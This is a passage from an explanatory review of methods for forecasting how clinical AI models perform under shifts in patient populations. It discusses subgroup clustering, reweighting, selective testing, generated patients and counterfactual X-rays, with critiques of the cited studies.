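A single factor for all patients may be too simple, because the unrecorded difference might affect only some of them. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) argues that methods that assume nothing about the mathematical form of the confounding are preferable, because nobody can test a model of unobserved variables, though it considers a model-based analysis better than none. Ding and VanderWeele's bound makes no such assumption, but its two ratios are still guesses. Steingrimsson and colleagues' method makes more use of the images and records a hospital has of its new patients.

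### Tests that should find nothing

A negative control is a test that should find no effect if the researcher's explanation is right. Suppose enriching a sample for older patients sets off a drift detector, and the researcher thinks the detector is responding to older anatomy. She could run it again on only the corners of the images, outside the patient's body. Another alert would suggest that equipment or imaging practice had changed along with age. Even without an alert, an unmeasured confounder would be possible, since frailty might be visible in the chest but not in the corners.

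A control of this kind can also test the detector. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* did this by making harmless changes to a network's internal numbers. When the experiment was repeated on two networks of different designs, the detector on the internal numbers again raised alerts and the one on the outputs raised none. Such controls cannot identify a patient characteristic that was not recorded.

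The methods differ in what they need from each source.

| Method | Needed from the pool | Needed from the new hospital | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search (Subbaswamy and colleagues) | Model's errors; every characteristic that is fixed or may change | Nothing | Fraction of patients to keep |
| Specified change (Thams and colleagues) | Model's errors; the characteristic that changes and those its frequency depends on | Nothing | Form and size of the change |
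| Changed odds of disease (Steingrimsson and colleagues) | Model's inputs, other measured characteristics, diagnoses | Same inputs and characteristics, without diagnoses | Range of η |
| Bound from two ratios | Error rate in each category | Share of each category | Both ratios |
| Negative control | Part of the data that the category should not affect | Nothing | Whether the category could affect it after all |

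### Finding groups in the images

Some unrecorded characteristics are visible in the images, and software can look for them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chest X-rays and skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They used a general-purpose image network to compress each image into a list of numbers, added the diagnostic model's outputs, and sorted the images into 15 groups with a clustering method. The sorting used no patient records, and the researchers needed diagnoses only afterwards, to calculate the model's accuracy in each group.

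They first tried the method on X-rays to which they had added two marks, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. In the training images, both marks were more common on X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, so the diagnostic model learned to rely on them. An analysis that accounted only for the lines missed the larger differences in accuracy caused by the tag. The clustering method had no information about either mark, but the groups it found revealed those differences.

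On unaltered chest X-rays, the model for enlarged hearts had an accuracy of about 90% in most of the groups but below 60% in some. The groups did not match sex, age or ethnicity well. Dividing the patients by recorded characteristics instead, such as sex, age and other diseases, revealed no group with such low accuracy. For skin lesions, the groups matched the colour and size of the lesion better than the patient's sex. In one group of 738 lesions, the model was right only 5% of the time.

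These gaps are not directly comparable with gaps between men and women. The group of 738 contained 721 benign lesions, so an accuracy of 5% means that the model wrongly classified about 700 of them as malignant. The clustering used the model's outputs, so it could group together lesions flagged as malignant, and where cancer is rare, most of those may be benign. Fifteen small groups will usually show a wider range of accuracy than two or three large ones. The researchers also averaged each image's results over all the recorded characteristics, which narrows the range for the conventional analysis. The artificial marks are therefore stronger evidence than the size of the gaps in real data that the method can find hidden causes of error.

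Such groups could also be used as categories for resampling, although Bissoto and colleagues did not try this. A new hospital could assign its own images to the groups without any diagnoses, count the images in each group, and combine the counts with the error rates from the pool. In the bedside example, if the clustering separated the two types of X-ray, the hospital would find that 76.2% of its images came from the bedside. The forecast would then be 0.762 × 20% + 0.238 × 10% = 17.6%, which is the true error rate, even though nobody had recorded how staff took the X-rays.

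## How simulated shifts compare with real ones

A simulated change in the patient population is a forecast that can be tested against what later happens. In the bedside example, the model's error rate was 14.9% at the original hospital, 15.4% in the age-enriched sample and 17.6% at a real hospital with the same age mix. The simulation correctly predicted that the error rate would rise, but it predicted a rise of about half a point when the true rise was nearly 3 points.

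Predicting the direction of a change is an easy test, since a coin toss would be right half the time. A more useful test is whether the simulation comes closer to the real result than a forecast of no change in performance. In the example it does, but only slightly, missing by 2.2 points instead of nearly 3. The real result is also uncertain. If the new hospital measures its 17.6% on 2,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the 95% interval extends about 1.7 points either way, and chance could explain any forecast error smaller than that.

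### The pandemic in Mississauga

Kore and colleagues studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, alongside their simulated ones. For the real shift, they drew source and target samples by date. Each sample held 500 images from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the two periods, and they moved both periods forward through the data. When the pandemic left too few patients in a period, they lengthened it until it held 500 images.

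The model's AUROC barely changed during the first wave. The combined detector signalled both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with this design because ten days after a new disease appears, two-thirds of the images in a 30-day target period still date from before it. Lengthening the period can add more old images. The steady AUROC is only partly reassuring. It covers 14 established findings that do not include COVID-19, so it cannot show whether the model would have missed the disease.

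This comparison does not test the demographic simulations, because in the pandemic a new disease appeared and many other patients stayed away, whereas the simulations changed the shares of men, older people or inpatients. For a direct test, researchers would resample images taken before the pandemic to match the ages and sexes of the patients who came in 2020. They would then run the model and the detector on that sample and compare the results with those for the real 2020 patients. Kore and colleagues do not report such a test.

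Moving both periods forward also hides slow change, because their midpoints stay 60 days apart. If the share of patients aged 65 and over rises by one percentage point a year, the two samples differ by only about 0.16 points. The combined detector needed a rise of 11.4 points, even with 4,000 images. To detect an ageing population, a hospital would have to keep an old source sample and wait for the difference to grow.

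### How much recorded characteristics explain

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from psychology, where large projects have repeated the same experiments in many places. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 such studies at 65 sites. The experiments tested, for example, whether people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. None involved clinical AI, but the laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could, which makes it easier to see how much of the difference between two sites comes from who took part.

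For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used one site's results to predict the other's, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They gave each prediction a 95% interval, but the second site's actual result fell inside it less than 95% of the time. In some cases the adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment made the predictions look more certain than they were. Adjusting also didn't always bring the prediction closer to the actual result.

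Jin and colleagues split the difference between two sites into a part that the recorded characteristics explain and a part that remains. The same split works for a model's error rate. Let p_g be category g's share of the pool and q_g its share at the new hospital, and let e_g and e′_g be the model's error rates for that category in the two places. Then

change in error rate = Σ (q_g − p_g)e_g + Σ q_g(e′_g − e_g).

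Resampling predicts the first sum but not the second, which is zero if within-category stability holds. In the bedside example, the first sum is about 0.6 points and the second is about 2.2 points.

The second sum is unknown until the new hospital has diagnoses, but Jin and colleagues found that the first kind of difference could often limit it. They measured both kinds of difference on a common scale. For the recorded characteristics, they divided each change in an average by that characteristic's standard deviation, then took the root mean square of the results. They divided the remaining difference by the standard deviation of the outcome after accounting for the recorded characteristics. On this scale, the remaining difference was usually smaller. Both tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

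They explain this with a model in which many small accidents decide who takes part in each place. These accidents don't depend on which characteristics were recorded, so recorded and unrecorded characteristics should shift by similar amounts relative to their normal variation. Part of any outcome is chance, which the accidents don't affect, so the remaining difference tends to be smaller. Intervals based on this rule contained the actual results about as often as they should and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

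The rule is less helpful for a model's error rate. In the bedside example, the share of older patients rises from 62% to 81%, which is 0.39 standard deviations. Each prediction is either right or wrong, and within the age groups this outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.36. Under the rule, the forecast could therefore be off by up to 0.39 × 0.36, or 14 percentage points, so the real error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. That range includes the true rate of 17.6%, but it also includes almost any rate a hospital would worry about.

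The reasoning behind the rule may not apply to a hospital, because Jin and colleagues exclude cases where recruitment changes, as when one study uses students and another only middle-aged people. A new nursing home near a hospital would be such a change.

Evidence from health data is also mixed. *Can the validity of a cohort be improved by reweighting* weighted participants in a Swedish health cohort by social characteristics and disease history to make them resemble the background population. The weighting somewhat improved estimates of mortality and of how often new disease occurred, but did not necessarily make them accurate. Other figures were already similar in the cohort and the population before weighting. The study examined patients' outcomes, not a model's performance.

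### Forecasts from another hospital's published figures

A hospital that cannot share its records can often publish a table of its patients' average characteristics. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) uses such a table to forecast a model's performance at the hospital, then compares the forecast with actual performance. A simulated shift should pass a similar test.

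Their method gives each patient in the pool a weight, chosen so that the weighted averages match the published table. Many sets of weights usually do this, so the method picks the set closest to equal weights. The solution has the form

w_i ∝ e^(ν·z_i),

where z_i lists patient i's values for the characteristics in the table, and the algorithm finds the numbers ν. If the table contains only the share of patients aged 65 and over, every older patient gets one weight and every younger patient another, as in stratified resampling.

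The table can also give separate averages for patients with and without the disease. The weights then reflect differences in how the disease relates to the other characteristics, which resampling by age or sex alone would miss. This requires the new hospital to already have diagnoses for its patients.

El-Hay and Yanover first tried the method on invented data in which a model's AUROC was about 0.84 in the original population and 0.73 in the new one. The forecasts were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between characteristics stayed much the same, and by 0.043 when they changed strongly. The published averages contain no information about those correlations. Both errors were well below the 0.11 error from using the original AUROC unadjusted.

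They then used British primary care records of people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, to predict intestinal surgery or death within three years. In one experiment, they trained models on English patients aged 64 or under and forecast their performance in older patients. In another, they trained on patients over 34 and forecast performance in younger ones. They left age out of the characteristics they used, making it a hidden difference between the groups. Complications occurred in 30.8% of the patients over 64 but only 8.1% of the rest. The forecasts were close to the actual AUROC, most clearly for the younger patients, where the model's performance had changed most. Forecasts of how English models would perform in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were also much more accurate than assuming no change.

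These patients all came from one national database, which probably made the task easier. Forecasts for databases elsewhere were less accurate. El-Hay and Yanover weighted their British records to match published figures for women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, then forecast how well existing scores would predict stroke. For one score, called ATRIA, the 95% interval around the forecast included the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the forecast was closer to the actual AUROC than the unadjusted British figure was.

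If the intervals had captured all the uncertainty, they should have included nearly all six results. Part of the error may come from how the outcome was defined, because the researchers counted deaths together with strokes in the British data, where general practices may not record a fatal stroke. Weighting by patient characteristics cannot correct a difference in how two databases define an outcome.

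Some of the method's failures are easy to detect. If the table lists patients with a condition that nobody in the pool has, no set of weights will match it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) makes the same point about weighting in the opposite direction, to make a new hospital's patients resemble those used for development. A missing combination is harder to notice. A pool might include people over 85 and people with kidney disease but nobody over 85 with kidney disease, and the weights could still match the table.

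### When only some patients have a diagnosis

So far, the forecasts have assumed that the pool's diagnoses are complete. In practice, a hospital often knows an outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for a change in the patient mix together. Each tested patient gets the product of two weights:

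w = (frequency of such patients at the new hospital / frequency at the old one) × (1 / chance of being tested).

Suppose 50% of patients at the old hospital and 80% at the new one are older, and the model is wrong on 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. Doctors at the old hospital test 25% of older patients and 75% of younger ones, so the error rate among tested patients is 12.5%. Correcting only for who got tested gives 15%, and correcting only for the difference in age mix gives 15.7%. Using both weights gives 18%, the true rate at the new hospital. Applying the new hospital's age mix to a table of error rates by age would also give 18%, because testing in this example depends only on age. The weight for testing becomes necessary when doctors also choose whom to test by other recorded characteristics, such as blood pressure.

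Ulichney and Coston's full method also predicts the model's error from each patient's characteristics, which makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights. They tested it on records from American intensive-care units. The training data came from one hospital with typical patients, and three other hospitals served as targets. The first target had younger patients and more African Americans, the second had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more people of unknown or "other" ethnicity.

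The first experiment used real patients, but the researchers simulated their outcomes and used a formula to decide which patients' outcomes were visible, so they knew the true error at each hospital. The combined method had the least bias at all three targets, but its typical error was not clearly the smallest at any of them. At two targets, a method that made only one correction did about as well, and at the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

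This experiment tests the calculation but not its main assumption, that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at every hospital. The simulation used the same formula to generate outcomes at every hospital, so the assumption was true by design. In further simulations where it was false, every method became biased. The methods were also biased when a characteristic missing from the data affected both the outcome and the decision to test.

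The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. Some estimates differed considerably. For low blood oxygen at the hospital with more white patients, for example, correcting only for testing gave a much lower error than the combined method. But tests that doctors never ordered have no results, so the experiment cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth. The seven Toronto hospitals that Subasri and colleagues studied would allow a stricter comparison, because the outcome there was death in hospital, which does not depend on whether a doctor orders a test.

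### Generated patients

When a group is too small for resampling, researchers can train a generator to produce artificial patients who resemble it. This can help because the generator also learns from patients outside the group. Suppose a model's true error rate is 15% in a group for which the pool contains only 20 patients. An estimate from those 20 will typically be off by 8 percentage points. If the researcher instead uses 500 similar patients for whom the error rate is 3 points different, the estimate will typically be off by only 3.4 points. Once the group has more than about 110 patients, an estimate from the group alone is typically more accurate. A generator automatically does something like using those similar patients. Producing 100,000 artificial patients removes the random error from drawing them, but it doesn't reduce the error from the data the generator learned from, which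 corresponds to the 3.4 points in this example.

Van Breugel and colleagues presented 3S, an early system of this kind, in 2023. A researcher trains a generator on the test records, then samples the characteristics that should change, using their new distribution, and has the generator fill in the rest of each record. To test 3S on a real population change, the team trained models on American cancer records and forecast the models' accuracy on British ones, using only some of the British patients' characteristics.

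Across the seven kinds of model listed in the paper, forecasts from generated records missed the actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. Forecasts from resampled American records missed by 16 points, and forecasts made with no adjustment missed by 24. The paper's own averages for the last two are slightly higher, at 18 and 26. Forecasts from the generated records also ranked the models correctly, which matters to a hospital choosing one.

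The accuracy of resampling varied by model. It missed by 21 to 37 points for random forests, bagged trees and nearest-neighbour models, but by less than 10 for the other four, and for one of those it was more accurate than the generated records. The three models with the largest errors can all memorise their training records. Some overlap between training and test records would produce this pattern, although van Breugel and colleagues describe the American records as a separate test set. With this much variation, the average gap of 14 points is a poor guide to how resampling would perform with another model.

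A generator also reproduces the associations in its training data. If 60% of the older patients in the pool had bedside X-rays, about 60% of the generated older patients will too. Even a perfect generator would therefore forecast an error rate of 15.4% in the bedside example, as resampling did, when the true rate was 17.6%. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the spread of their results to measure uncertainty. That spread reflects the randomness of training but not the gaps in the records, which all the generators share because they learn from the same data.

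Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) later studied small groups of intensive-care patients in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. They generated hourly vital signs for the first 24 hours of a stay and divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. For each group, they treated a model's AUROC on 80% of the real patients as the true value. They then compared two estimates of that value, one from the remaining 20% of real patients and one from generated patients.

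| Records and outcome | Average AUROC error, small real sample | Average AUROC error, generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| eICU, stay of more than 3 days | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| MIMIC-III, stay of more than 3 days | 0.067 | 0.042 |

The best generator reduced the error by 33% to 43% and gave the better estimate in 72% to 84% of groups. The real samples were very small. In the smaller collection, MIMIC-III, they averaged about 107 patients, of whom about nine died.

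The comparison favours the generator over the small real sample, however, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on the same patients they used to measure the model's true performance. A hospital with only the 20% would have to train its generator on those few patients, and a hospital with the other 80% could test the model on them directly. The study also did not try to predict performance at a hospital whose patients were left out of the generator's training. One of the reported success rates, 76%, is not a possible share of 32 groups. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the study counted only 25 groups, perhaps because the others had too few patients or deaths.

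The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the generator. On the full patient population, the AUROC measured on generated patients differed from the real one by 0.13 to 0.19 with the worst generator and by 0.003 to 0.014 with the best. The generator whose patients were hardest to tell from real ones was not the most accurate for testing models. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that generators tend to smooth their training data and average out rare patterns, and that a finished model, unlike one trained on the generated data, cannot adapt to the smoothing. Losing rare patterns is a particular drawback for safety testing, since they may be the ones a model gets wrong.

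### Images of the same patient with another recorded sex

A generator can alter one characteristic of a real patient instead of inventing a new one. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) show how a man's chest X-ray might look if his recorded sex were female, or if another scanner had taken it. Their generator compresses the image into numbers meant to represent the patient's individual anatomy, then changes the sex or scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The altered image keeps the original's diagnosis, so researchers can score a model on it.

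The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays of one sex from a Spanish collection, then tested them on X-rays of the other. For each network, they compared the change in performance on altered images with the change on real images of the other sex. They repeated the comparison for a change of scanner, for changes of sex and scanner together, and for mammograms from different machines. They measured performance by average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) for X-rays and by AUROC for mammograms.

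| Change | Comparisons | Direction correct | Correlation with real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 18 | 83% | 0.85 |
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 18 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Sex and scanner, chest X-ray | 36 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 27 | 96% | 0.69 |

For recorded sex, the altered images predicted the correct direction of change for 15 of 18 networks (83%). They reflected the loss of performance on men better than the other methods did, but every method gave inconsistent results for networks tested on women. If all three errors were among the networks tested on women, the altered images were right for only six of those nine. Changing sex affected performance less than changing scanners did, and small effects are harder to predict. The real test set also contained only 240 images of women with pneumonia, so chance may account for part of the disagreement.

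The altered images came closer to the real change than the methods Stammel and colleagues compared them with. Their average error was 0.011 for networks tested on women, against 0.017 for the best alternative, and 0.013 against 0.018 for networks tested on men. The alternatives were simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (a correction to the midtones), which have little to do with a patient's sex. None of them was resampling, so the study does not show whether altered images predict the effect of a demographic shift better than resampling real patients from the pool.

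The real results used as the standard came from resampling. Stammel and colleagues sampled images of patients of the other sex so that the mix of age groups and the pneumonia rate matched the original test set. This separates the effect of sex from those of age and pneumonia, but it means the altered images predicted performance on a matched sample. At a hospital where women are older than men, or have pneumonia more often, the change in performance could be different.

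The altered images may also differ in more than sex. The generator learns whatever distinguishes men's and women's X-rays in its training data, and Stammel and colleagues say this may include differences in how staff took the images. They therefore interpret the results as a network's sensitivity to image features associated with recorded sex, not as an effect of biological sex alone.

The generator had been trained on images of both sexes and from every scanner in the tests, though not on images of the test patients. Its training did not require pneumonia diagnoses. The method is therefore most useful to a hospital that has many images of a group but few confirmed diagnoses. With enough diagnoses, the hospital could test the model on the real patients.
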